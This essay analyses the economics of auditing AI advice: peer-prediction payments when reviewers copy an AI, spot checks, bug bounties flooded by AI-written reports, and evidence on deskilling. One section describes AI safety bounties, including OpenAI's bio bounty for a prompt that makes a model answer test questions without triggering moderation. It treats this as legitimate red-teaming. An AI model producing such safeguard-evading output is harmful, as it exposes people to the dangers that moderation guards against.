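Copying the AI pays more than honest reading under both schemes, even before subtracting the cost of reading. Rewarding agreement beyond chance stops people from profiting by always giving the same answer, but the AI's answers vary from one proposal to the next, so copying them looks like real agreement. Copying pays almost six times as much as honest reading.

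To deter collusion, Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each person's peer at random after the reports are in. This makes it harder for two friends to arrange their answers, but it does nothing about strangers whose answers agree because they consulted the same AI.

In Canice Prendergast's economic model of "yes men," an employee has an opinion about a project and also some idea of what the boss thinks. If pay depends on matching the boss, no scoring formula can extract the employee's own opinion alone. A reviewer who thinks the other reviewers will copy the AI is in the same position, because the AI's answer reveals what they will say.

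Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that whenever careful judgment takes effort, there are situations where everyone is better off reporting an easier judgment instead. This holds for any scheme that uses only people's reports and assumes no prior knowledge of how their impressions relate. For example, students who grade each other's essays can agree by judging length or grammar, and the scheme has no way to distinguish this from the kind of agreement the teacher wanted.

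### How many paid workers copy an AI?

The best-known estimates of how often crowd workers use AI are from 2023 and probably out of date. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for short paid tasks, to summarize texts. Using keystroke data and a classifier trained to recognize AI-written summaries, they estimated that workers had produced 33–46% of the summaries with AI help.

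*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) repeated the exercise with 168 workers on Prolific, a similar site that caters to researchers. The classifier labeled 55% of summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied text, and 9% when the worker hadn't. Since 53% of workers copied text, that implies about a third of summaries overall. Nobody had told these workers not to use AI. Summaries are also unusually easy to produce with a chatbot, so the share may have been lower for tasks such as labeling images.

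AI can now do many other paid tasks. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on the standard tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, and found that having a model do them instead is feasible and saves money. Promising the model a reward made no detectable difference to its accuracy. An incentive payment can persuade a worker to try harder, but it can't increase the worker's effort on a task they have already delegated.

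### How often must the buyer check?

Gao and colleagues recommend dropping peer comparison. The buyer has a trusted person review a random share of the proposals, rewards reviewers for matching that person, and pays a fixed sum for everything else. Let f be the share the buyer checks, R the payment per point, and c the cost of reading. A reviewer expects a score of s_read against the trusted review by reading and s_copy by copying the AI. Reading pays if

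fR·s_read − c > fR·s_copy,

which means that the buyer must check more than

f = c/(R(s_read − s_copy)).

The fixed sum appears on both sides and cancels. So does everyone else's behavior, because no payment depends on it.

Suppose the trusted reviewer is as reliable as a careful reader and the buyer again rewards agreement beyond chance, so that s_read is 0.08. With R = $2,500 and c = $50, the required rates are:

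| Score from copying the AI | Share the buyer must check |
|---|---|
| 0 (AI unrelated to quality) | 25% |
| 0.04 | 50% |
| 0.06 | 100% |
| 0.08 (AI as good as a careful reader) | No share is enough |

Doubling the payment per point halves the share. If copying scores as well as reading, the buyer has no reason to pay for ordinary reading unless it wants the information that only an independent reader would add.

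Gao and colleagues prove that, for every peer-comparison scheme they knew of, using peer comparison instead of a fixed sum to pay for unchecked proposals never reduces the checks needed to make honesty the best outcome for everyone, and it can increase them. In the example with an uninformative AI, the buyer would have to check 87% of proposals instead of 25%, because copiers would earn 0.455 points on each unchecked proposal.

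Gao and colleagues had already used spot checks without peer comparison in a large class for three years and reported that they worked well. But they ignored the cost of rewards in their analysis, which makes sense for grades but not for cash. When AI errors are rare, cash rewards for spot checks have the same problem as simple pay for accuracy. The proof by Yin and colleagues covers both, as well as pay for agreeing with coworkers. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, and a check that costs $50 per case catches half of its errors. If the buyer verifies a tenth of the answers, the reward for a verified correct answer has to be $50,000 to cover the cost of the check.

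### Subtracting what the AI already says

A buyer can also ask the AI the same questions and stop paying for agreement that the AI's answers account for. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) groups questions by the AI's answer and calculates agreement beyond chance within each group. Among proposals that the AI rates good, people who copy it always say "good", so they agree as often on different proposals as on the same one and score zero.

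Honest readers still score 0.08 if the AI's answers are unrelated to quality. They score 0.066 if the AI is as good as they are but its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, because their impressions contain information that its answer lacks. But if the AI judges 98% of proposals correctly, their impressions add little. Their score drops to 0.006, and a point has to be worth about $8,000 instead of $625 to cover the cost of reading.

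The method works perfectly only if the buyer's copy of the AI's answers accounts for all the agreement among copiers. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five models, including GPT-4, and found that it generally doesn't. Two answers from the same model remained correlated even after the researchers allowed for a third. When the buyer used the same model as the cheats, a weaker condition mostly held, in which human answers were more strongly related to each other than to the AI's. That is enough to protect against people who copy the AI or answer at random. It doesn't protect against someone who does the work and then blends in the AI's answer, though few people would go to that trouble.

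They then took real labels from paid workers and replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats. Up to 20% of all workers copied GPT-4, up to another 20% guessed, and up to another 20% nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where 50% is no better than chance. The figures in brackets are for the hardest tenth of the simulated crowds.

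| What workers judged | Agreement beyond chance | After allowing for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a comment is hateful | 84% (75%) | 85% (81%) |
| Whether it is offensive | 92% (88%) | 94% (91%) |
| Whether it is toxic | 89% (83%) | 91% (87%) |
| Which of two AI answers is better | 70% (43%) | 85% (77%) |

Allowing for the AI made little difference for comments but a large one for preferences between answers. The buyer could run the AI on only half of the questions and still beat the ordinary method in almost every case. If the buyer doesn't know which model people are using, Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring everyone against several models and keeping each person's lowest score.

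These results are about detection. Nobody received payments based on the scores, so the study doesn't show whether such payments would make people work harder. The models are also old. Zhang and colleagues say that if AI becomes much better than people, the agreement that remains may no longer reflect the truth, and the method could reward people for sharing a mistake.

### Do people respond to these payments?

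Experiments with people give mixed results, and most of them predate chatbots. Gao and colleagues list three studies from 2011 to 2014 in which participants reported truthfully, and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues point out that one of the successful studies offered many possible answers, which made it harder for participants to coordinate on one without doing the work. Participants who all used the same AI could coordinate by reporting its answer, even with many to choose from.

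*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the truth serum in several studies, mostly by asking people what they recognized. According to *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of survey methods, the serum did better than having people swear a solemn oath to tell the truth. The review also notes that researchers can tell participants that honest answers will earn the most without explaining the formula. An experiment run this way tests people's belief in that promise as much as it tests the formula.

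Researchers still use the serum with online workers. In *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), Prolific participants answered subjective questions about fairness, and the 10% with the highest truth-serum scores got a $5 bonus. Paying only the top scorers creates a contest, which can weaken the incentive to be honest. The serum didn't fit questions with numerical answers, so for those the researchers paid $5 for the most detailed and persuasive written reasons. A buyer can at least inspect written reasons, though an AI can write those too.

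### What a lone dissenter earns

Suppose everyone else copies the AI, and one person does the work and finds that it is wrong.

| Payment scheme | Reward for the dissenter |
|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.784 for correctly saying "poor", against 0.917 for going along with "good" |
| Truth serum | A loss if the dissenter is really alone |
| Agreement beyond chance | Less than the copiers get |
| Agreement after allowing for the AI | Zero on average, the same as the copiers |
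| Spot checks | A reward if the buyer happens to check that answer |

The truth serum scores dissenters higher when they are a small minority than when only one person dissents. If people predict that 1% will disagree with the AI and 3% do, each dissenter's answer scores ln 3, or about 1.1. If the prediction is the same but only one person in 1,000 disagrees, that person's answer scores about −2.3.

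So a lone dissenter needs the buyer to find out the truth at least some of the time. The buyer could make spot checks more useful by allowing for the AI's answer there as well. In the earlier example, checking 30% of proposals would then make reading worthwhile whatever the other reviewers did, even if the AI were as good as a careful reader.

Gao and colleagues also suggest future research on letting the chance that a buyer investigates an answer depend on what people report. A buyer could investigate every answer that contradicts the AI and ignore the rest. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and a $50 check catches half of its errors, a reward of $5,000 for each correct dissent would just cover the cost of checking. But on a yes-or-no question, someone who contradicted the AI every time without checking anything would be right in 2% of cases and collect $100 per question on average. To prevent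 this, the buyer would also have to charge more than $100 for each wrong dissent.

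## Do bounties bring shared errors to light?

Bounties can expose shared errors that a searcher can prove, if someone is willing to pay for the proof. A bounty is a prize for the first person to report a verified error. The buyer pays nothing to people who copy the AI, and doesn't have to score anyone's judgments or know where the error is. But someone has to review every report, and AI has made reports much easier to write.

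A bounty is a rival payoff, but unlike a trader or a contestant, a bounty hunter has to hand over the evidence to get paid.

### One prize and several searchers

Searching for an error pays if

prize × chance of finding it first > cost of searching.

In the earlier example, the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and a $50 check catches half of its errors. A lone searcher therefore has a 1% chance of finding an error with each check, so a $5,000 prize just covers the cost on average. That is small compared with the $10 million in damage from an error that costs 10,000 users $1,000 each.

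A larger prize attracts more searchers, who reduce each other's chances. If n people check independently, and everyone who finds the error is equally likely to be first, each person's chance of winning is

0.02 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)/n.

People keep joining as long as the expected prize covers their $50.

| Prize | Searchers | Chance that someone finds an existing error | Share of correct reports that are duplicates | Average payout per question |
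|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 | 50% | 0% | $50 |
| $10,000 | 3 | 87.5% | 42% | $175 |
| $20,000 | 7 | 99.2% | 72% | $397 |
| $40,000 | 15 | almost 100% | 87% | $800 |

The buyer pays only once per error, but the prize has to be large enough to cover everyone's checks, including the wasted ones. Raising it from $5,000 to $10,000 reveals many more errors, while raising it from $20,000 to $40,000 mostly adds duplicate reports. In software, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022), 30–40% of submissions are duplicates, and researchers may spend weeks on a bug that somebody else reports first. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) points out that buyers will struggle to set the right reward if they don't know how much work a bug takes, how many people are looking, or how much their findings overlap.

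The table assumes that searchers find and miss errors independently. If they all use the same AI to search, they succeed or fail together. A $20,000 prize would then attract four people, and the chance of finding the error would stay at 50%.

### What higher rewards bring in

Software companies have run bounties for years, and Google has published unusually detailed data. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after Google raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. Over the next six months, the average payment per bug rose by 177%, but the number of bugs found rose by only 37%, from 35 to 48 a month.

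The increase was much larger for the most valuable bugs. Researchers went from finding about one bug every three months in Google's most sensitive systems to finding more than three a month. Two Google programs that kept their rewards the same saw no significant change. These are small numbers from one company, and something else may have changed at the same time.

The higher rewards did not noticeably increase the number of newcomers, though a few of those who came were very productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that some bug hunters are professionals who search for a living and choose the work that pays best, and that others come across a bug while using a product and need only enough money to make it worth writing up. A nurse who notices that an AI's recommended dose is causing side effects is in the second group. A modest bounty could persuade the nurse to report the error, but it would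 be too small to pay a professional to look for errors nobody has noticed.

### A search that took half an hour

AI can greatly reduce the effort of searching. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves that now help secure much of the web. The curves depend on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation, and some people suspected a backdoor. In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the origin of the seeds, tripled if the winner gave it to charity. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, he promised half the prize for explaining a single seed, so that nobody would hold back a partial answer.

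The announcement also repeated the common belief that an NSA employee had made the seeds from English sentences like "Jerry deserves a raise" and then forgotten them. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning that theory. In under 30 minutes, the model found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) confirmed this with a program that reproduces the seeds.

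The bounty worked even though its announcement pointed searchers in the wrong direction, because Valsorda accepted any method and anyone could check the result. The case is weaker evidence that the money mattered, because Anthropic's team gave the prize away and Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) says the aim was to settle concerns about the standard. Some searches also take longer. An attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, took one researcher and Claude a week, according to Anthropic.

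If AI cut the cost of the check from $50 to $5, a $500 prize would be enough to attract a lone searcher. If the buyer left the prize at $5,000, it would attract 19 searchers, and 89% of their correct reports would be duplicates.

### When reports cost almost nothing

AI can also write a convincing report of an error that doesn't exist. Suppose such a report costs 50 cents and has a one-in-1,000 chance of winning the $5,000 prize, through luck or a reviewer's mistake. It brings in $5 on average, so sending thousands is profitable. If each report costs $100 to review, the buyer spends an average of $100,000 on reviews for every $5,000 prize the spammers win.

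Low-quality AI submissions helped to end the bounty at curl, a widely used data transfer tool. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reports that curl received seven submissions within 16 hours in January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, its lead maintainer, stopped the payments at the end of that month. LWN describes what he had tried first. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Shaming people in public worked slightly better, but not well enough.

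Rejecting every report written with AI would also have excluded good ones. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

Other programs kept paying but made it harder to take part. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists these programs' rules.

| Program or platform | Rule |
|---|---|
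| Cantina | Researchers pay a deposit with each report and lose it if the report is spam |
| Immunefi | Newcomers can send one report every 24 hours until one earns a payment |
| Code4rena | A researcher's record of valid reports determines how many they can send |
| GitHub | Each report needs a working demonstration of the bug |
| Node.js | Newcomers without a track record can't submit at all |
| Bugcrowd | Mass submission of low-effort reports leads to a permanent ban |

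Even a small deposit can deter spam. If spammers forfeited $5 for each rejected report, they would lose about 50 cents per report on average instead of making a profit. Honest researchers who expected the buyer to wrongly reject a tenth of their reports would forfeit an average of 50 cents per report in deposits, but they would have a 90% chance of the prize.

Demanding more proof can put a much heavier burden on honest researchers. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and got no reward, because the reviewers wanted a demonstration that would have required breaking in. Rules that depend on a track record are hardest on people like the nurse, who may only ever find one error.

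Oyama and colleagues model this trade-off for a company whose bugs attackers are also trying to find. In their main example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert searchers from about 26 to nine. The company has fewer reports to review, but attackers find more of the bugs first. The company benefits only if reviewing reports is expensive enough, and that threshold rises with the cost of an attack. The harm is easy to overlook because each remaining expert wins more often and the platform's figures per researcher improve. The model doesn't include spam, so it leaves out the main benefit of stricter rules.

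### Paying people to find mistakes in papers

A scientific paper, like an AI model, can lead many people into the same error. Nature Careers' *Cash for catching scientific errors* gives the example of a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that influenced austerity policies in Europe. Three years later a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, found mistakes in its spreadsheet.

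Since the priority rule gives scientists little credit for such work, the psychologist Malte Elson and colleagues at the University of Bern set up ERROR, a project that pays for it. Investigators examine highly cited papers, along with their data and code. In an article quoted by Slashdot, Elson says investigators earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the errors are. Authors get 250 francs for taking part and another 250 if the investigator finds no errors or only minor ones.

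ERROR differs from an ordinary bounty because it pays investigators a basic fee even when the paper is sound. If 5% of papers contained a major error and reading one properly took 1,000 francs' worth of work, a prize for major errors alone would have to be 20,000 francs to cover that work on average. ERROR also assigns investigators to particular papers, which prevents duplicated work and avoids the volunteer's dilemma.

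But authors have to agree to the examination, as The Transmitter explains, and may refuse if they suspect a problem in their own work. Finding an error also doesn't guarantee a correction. In ERROR's first completed review, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack examined a paper by Jan Wessel, and the journal's editor declined to publish a correction. Elson, Hussey and colleagues, in *ERЯOR*, want to establish whether the benefits of such checks exceed their costs. They plan to count the grants that go to research based on flawed papers, and the better ideas those grants could have paid for.

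### Bounties on AI models

Bounties on AI models mostly reward people for finding bias or getting around safeguards. In 2021 Twitter offered up to $3,500 for evidence of bias in the algorithm it had used to crop pictures. The winner altered images of faces and showed that the algorithm favored ones that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Proving this took many careful comparisons, because a single badly cropped picture would not have been enough.

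In March 2026 OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for reports of ways people could abuse its products or the products could cause harm (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek reports that the program covers AI agents that act for users or have access to their data. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* notes that it excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that merely produce, for example, rude language. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

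OpenAI's bounties for biological risks define success much more precisely. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who found one prompt that made the model answer all five test questions without triggering moderation. In July 2026 OpenAI turned this into a permanent private program and raised the reward to $50,000.

These programs test safeguards and largely exclude ordinary advice. If a chatbot gave thousands of pharmacists the same wrong answer about a drug interaction, the error might count as direct harm but might not have a discrete fix. A developer is still well placed to run a bounty for such mistakes, because it can correct the model for all 10,000 users at once.

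### Errors that bounties miss

There is no agreed way to prove some errors, so nobody can say who has earned the prize. For example, two experts may never agree on whether a model's reply to a grieving customer was tactless. Factual questions can be difficult too, because answer keys are sometimes wrong, as Agarwal and colleagues found. A reviewer who trusts a wrong key, or consults the same AI, may reject a correct report.

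Bounty hunters are unlikely to look for an error that nobody suspects. If they believed the AI's error rate was 0.1% instead of 2%, the prize would have to be $100,000 instead of $5,000 to attract even one of them. Paying people a fee to check a random sample of answers would help, because they would look whether or not they expected to find an error.

Bounties may not expose errors that embarrass the payer, because the payer usually decides what qualifies. A developer can exclude such errors, offer too little to attract anyone, or settle the matter privately.

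Independent funders can deal with part of this. Neither NIST nor the NSA paid for the seeds bounty. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) credits a group of engineers who used their own money. Amir Omidi, one of the 11 contributors to Valsorda's prize, was also on the winning team, but that hardly matters because anyone can rerun the calculation. If the proof had depended on someone's judgment, the funders would have needed an adjudicator with no stake in the result.

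Outsiders can also investigate without a prize. Jané and Mvududu (2026), in *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials*, describe their initiative to audit published trials. Its first two audits found 139 violations of research integrity, and 26 clinical guidelines had cited the flawed trials.

But an independent funder can't make a developer correct its model or a journal correct a paper. Independent bounties are also public goods, so they depend on volunteers like Valsorda's contributors.

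## Does it pay to become able to audit AI advice?

Learning to audit AI advice is worthwhile for people who will review many high-stakes answers and whose clients or employers reward them for the errors they catch. For most other people the benefit is small, and it shrinks as AI becomes more accurate. The bounty hunters and reviewers described so far already had audit expertise, the knowledge and skill needed to tell when AI advice is wrong. Acquiring it takes years, and people who start can't know how many errors will be left to find when they finish.

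### What training adds to a reviewer's pay

The yearly return on audit expertise is roughly

cases reviewed × error rate × chance of catching an error × stake × share the auditor is paid.

An untrained reviewer also catches some errors, so the benefit of training comes only from the additional errors a trained reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer sees 5,000 cases a year, the AI is wrong in 2% of them, and training raises the chance of catching an error by 50 percentage points. The reviewer then catches 50 more errors a year. If each one caught saves $1,000 and the reviewer receives a fifth of that as higher pay, training raises their pay by $10,000 a year. If training takes three years and costs $50,000 a year in lost earnings, the reviewer needs 15 years of higher pay to recover the $150,000, ignoring interest.

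| What changes | Added pay per year | Years to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10,000 | 15 |
| The error rate falls to 0.2% | $1,000 | 150 |
| The error rate falls to 0.2%, but each answer reaches 20 users | $20,000 | 7.5 |
| The same, but only one of the 20 users pays | $1,000 | 150 |
| The error rate stays at 2%, and the stake rises to $10,000 | $100,000 | 1.5 |

Learning to audit AI advice becomes more valuable as more people use the advice, because each correction helps more of them. But the reviewer gains only if those people pay, and often they don't. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that the work of checking poor AI output often falls on those who receive it, such as judges, teachers and colleagues. A teacher who becomes good at spotting AI errors in homework isn't paid more for it.

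The return on learning to audit AI advice also has to last. If the error rate fell by 30% a year and nothing else changed, the added pay would be $10,000 in the first year and $7,000 in the second, and the total over all years would never exceed about $33,000. The stakes would have to grow by 43% a year to keep the added pay at $10,000.

A little training may be worth more than a moderate amount. An extension of the model in *Training for Obsolescence* (2025) assumes that basic knowledge of a skill stays valuable because people need it to use and oversee AI, that intermediate ability has a low return because AI replaces it, and that advanced expertise earns a large premium. Under these assumptions, a student who continues past the basics gains little until they reach advanced expertise.

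### Why some checking survives

The formula takes the error rate as given, but people who deliver AI-assisted work may take less care when nobody checks it. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Suppose a consulting firm drafts reports with AI, and reading one carefully before sending it costs the firm $50. A report sent without that reading costs the client $1,000 on average. For $40, the client can hire an expert who always detects such a report in time to prevent the loss. If the expert detects one, the firm pays a $500 penalty.

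If the client always checked, the firm would always take care, so the client could stop checking. But the firm would then have no reason to take care, and checking would become worthwhile again. Behavior settles where neither side gains by changing. The firm is indifferent between taking care and being careless when the chance of a check times $500 equals $50, so the client checks 10% of reports. The client is indifferent between checking and not checking when the chance of carelessness times $1,000 equals $40, so 4% of reports are careless.

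| What changes | Reports the client checks | Careless reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 4% |
| The penalty doubles to $1,000 | 5% | 4% |
| A check costs $10 | 10% | 1% |
| Taking care costs the firm $200 | 40% | 4% |
| The expert recognizes only half of careless reports | 20% | 8% |

A larger penalty reduces checking but leaves carelessness unchanged. Cheaper checks reduce carelessness without reducing the demand for checks. If experts become less skilled, clients have to check more often and still get more careless work.

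This sustains some demand for auditors, since suppliers would become more careless without them. But this effect applies only to mistakes that a supplier could avoid and would avoid if clients were checking. Shared errors that even a careful supplier misses do not become more common when clients stop checking, so clients have no added reason to start again.

### Verification as the scarce skill

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect verification to become one of the most valuable kinds of work. In their model, the cost of having AI do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

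w × t/S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the truth comes out, and S is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment can take years to fail, and whoever approved it is responsible throughout. Computing power can grow much faster than the supply of experienced people, so AI produces more and more work that nobody can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues argue that income will move to people and firms that can verify results and accept liability for them.

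High pay for verifiers would also limit how much verifying gets done. Suppose wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5. A verifier with four times the experience then earns eight times as much, so even if they do four times as many checks in the same time, each check costs twice as much. A firm that bears little of the harm from an error will do without them. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect expert verifiers to work mainly where failure is expensive for the firm, as in healthcare, finance and defense, and perhaps to gather in a few companies that insure the results of AI work. The core version of their model takes wages and checking budgets as given, so it can't show how far verifiers' pay would rise.

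The premium may also be temporary, because an expert's corrections to an AI become training data that helps it work without the expert. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse. Experts as a group would gain by withholding their knowledge, but if one refuses the work, another will do it for the money.

Their model also includes the argument that automation cuts off the supply of new experts, which they call the Missing Junior Loop. In its simple form, experience changes at the rate

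time on routine work + time on simulated practice − d × S,

where d is the rate at which experience fades. If people spend half their time on routine work and d is 0.1 a year, S settles at 5. If automation cuts routine work to a tenth of their time and nothing replaces it, S falls to about 2.5 after ten years and eventually to 1. At unchanged wages, a check then costs twice as much after ten years and five times as much in the end.

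Simulated practice could make up the difference, and Catalini and colleagues think AI can make it more efficient than learning on the job. But someone has to pay for time in a simulator, whereas a junior employee earns a salary while learning.

### Learning from the best experts

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models what happens when people can learn a skill only by working beside someone who has it. Each person starts as a novice and then becomes an expert, as skilled as the expert they worked for. This knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody can fully write it down, so a contract can't guarantee its transfer. Novices have no savings, can't borrow against future earnings, and can't be paid less than zero, so they can offer only their labor in exchange for training.

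Suppose ten top experts, all with a skill of 100, employ ten novices each. AI then takes over some of the routine work, and each expert needs only six. The other 40 novices find jobs with experts whose skill is 60, who can now afford to hire. Output rises at once and every novice still has a job, but the next generation's average skill is 84 instead of 100. The displaced novices would give up future income to stay with the best experts, but they have no way to offer it.

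Automation can also have the opposite effect. If it saved each top expert enough time to run two projects with six novices each, all 100 novices could work with a top expert. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, perhaps because the time savings are still small or because an expert can supervise only a limited number of people.

The two positions are compatible, and Catalini and colleagues hold both. Scarcity rewards people who already have the skill, while automation makes it harder for others to acquire it. High pay would normally attract more trainees, but in Ide's model those who want to train can't pay for training. Ide's main model also leaves out learning from the AI itself. Whether novices learn this way depends on how they use it.

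### Do people learn less when AI helps?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 online participants, 1,058 of whom were included in the analysis. Some participants could consult GPT-5, which already had the solutions, while they worked on a set of problems. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

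| Trial | Participants analyzed | Solved after having AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after having AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Participants had to solve at least three practice problems to stay in the analysis, and weaker ones could do that by asking the AI. The second trial used a test taken before any help was given to select participants, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

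How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second trial, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference may not be an effect of the AI. The trials lasted only about 15 minutes and paid everyone the same regardless of performance. Some participants may have lost patience more than skill, and nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

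Shen and Tamkin's experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) comes closer to testing audit expertise. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills*, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill needed to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI learned to find errors by making more mistakes and fixing them alone.

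In the AI group, four people who repeatedly had the AI find and fix their problems averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who let the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, but their scores fit the pattern in the second trial by Liu and colleagues.

Tutoring studies have similar findings. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe a trial in which some high school students could have an AI solve their math practice problems. These students did better than the others during practice but worse on a later test without AI. Liu and colleagues note that a second tool in that trial, which guided students through the problems, partly reduced the harm. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that doctors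 who trained with AI later performed better on measures of colonoscopy quality, though the study covered only six doctors.

### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The most widely discussed evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarized by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The study covered 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centers that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they performed without AI.

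The study was observational, and several other things may have changed. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with some 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may just have changed their habits. Zhou notes the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly. A larger share of patients after the change were men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that difference can't explain the decline.

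A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
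|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse than before they had used AI. The trial can't rule out a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, and some of the inexperienced ones performed fewer than 20 procedures in the last phase. It also tested something slightly different, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still had it on other days and may have relaxed when it was off. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

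*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. Time (2026) reports that Sam Gilbert, who researches cognition at University College London, doubts that AI will cause widespread loss of skills. But losses may take much longer than a few months to appear. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for over a decade. When they lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

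The evidence that AI can stop beginners from learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes experts forget. If experts do need practice to keep their skills, that practice may not cost much. The reviewer who earns an extra $10,000 could work without AI for a tenth of the year and lose about $1,000 of the extra income.

### Are people still investing in these skills?

Fewer US students are learning the computer science that could help them audit AI advice. Undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in fall 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate programs lost 18% of their students and graduate programs lost 27%.

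Even a lasting drop in enrollment would reduce the number of experts slowly. If careers last 40 years, entering classes that are 18% smaller would shrink the profession by less than half a percent a year, or about 4.5% after a decade. A shortage of reviewers could therefore be hard to see at first and slow to repair. Enrollment is also a rough measure of audit expertise, since some of the missing students might never have reached an advanced level and others may be learning to program elsewhere.

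Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young ...* that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total headcount has not clearly fallen. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

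These figures can't test Ide's mechanism, which depends on whom novices work for, not how many have jobs. Ide cites anecdotal reports that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, as the model predicts. In medicine, fear of liability could also leave hospitals with fewer diagnosticians to learn from.

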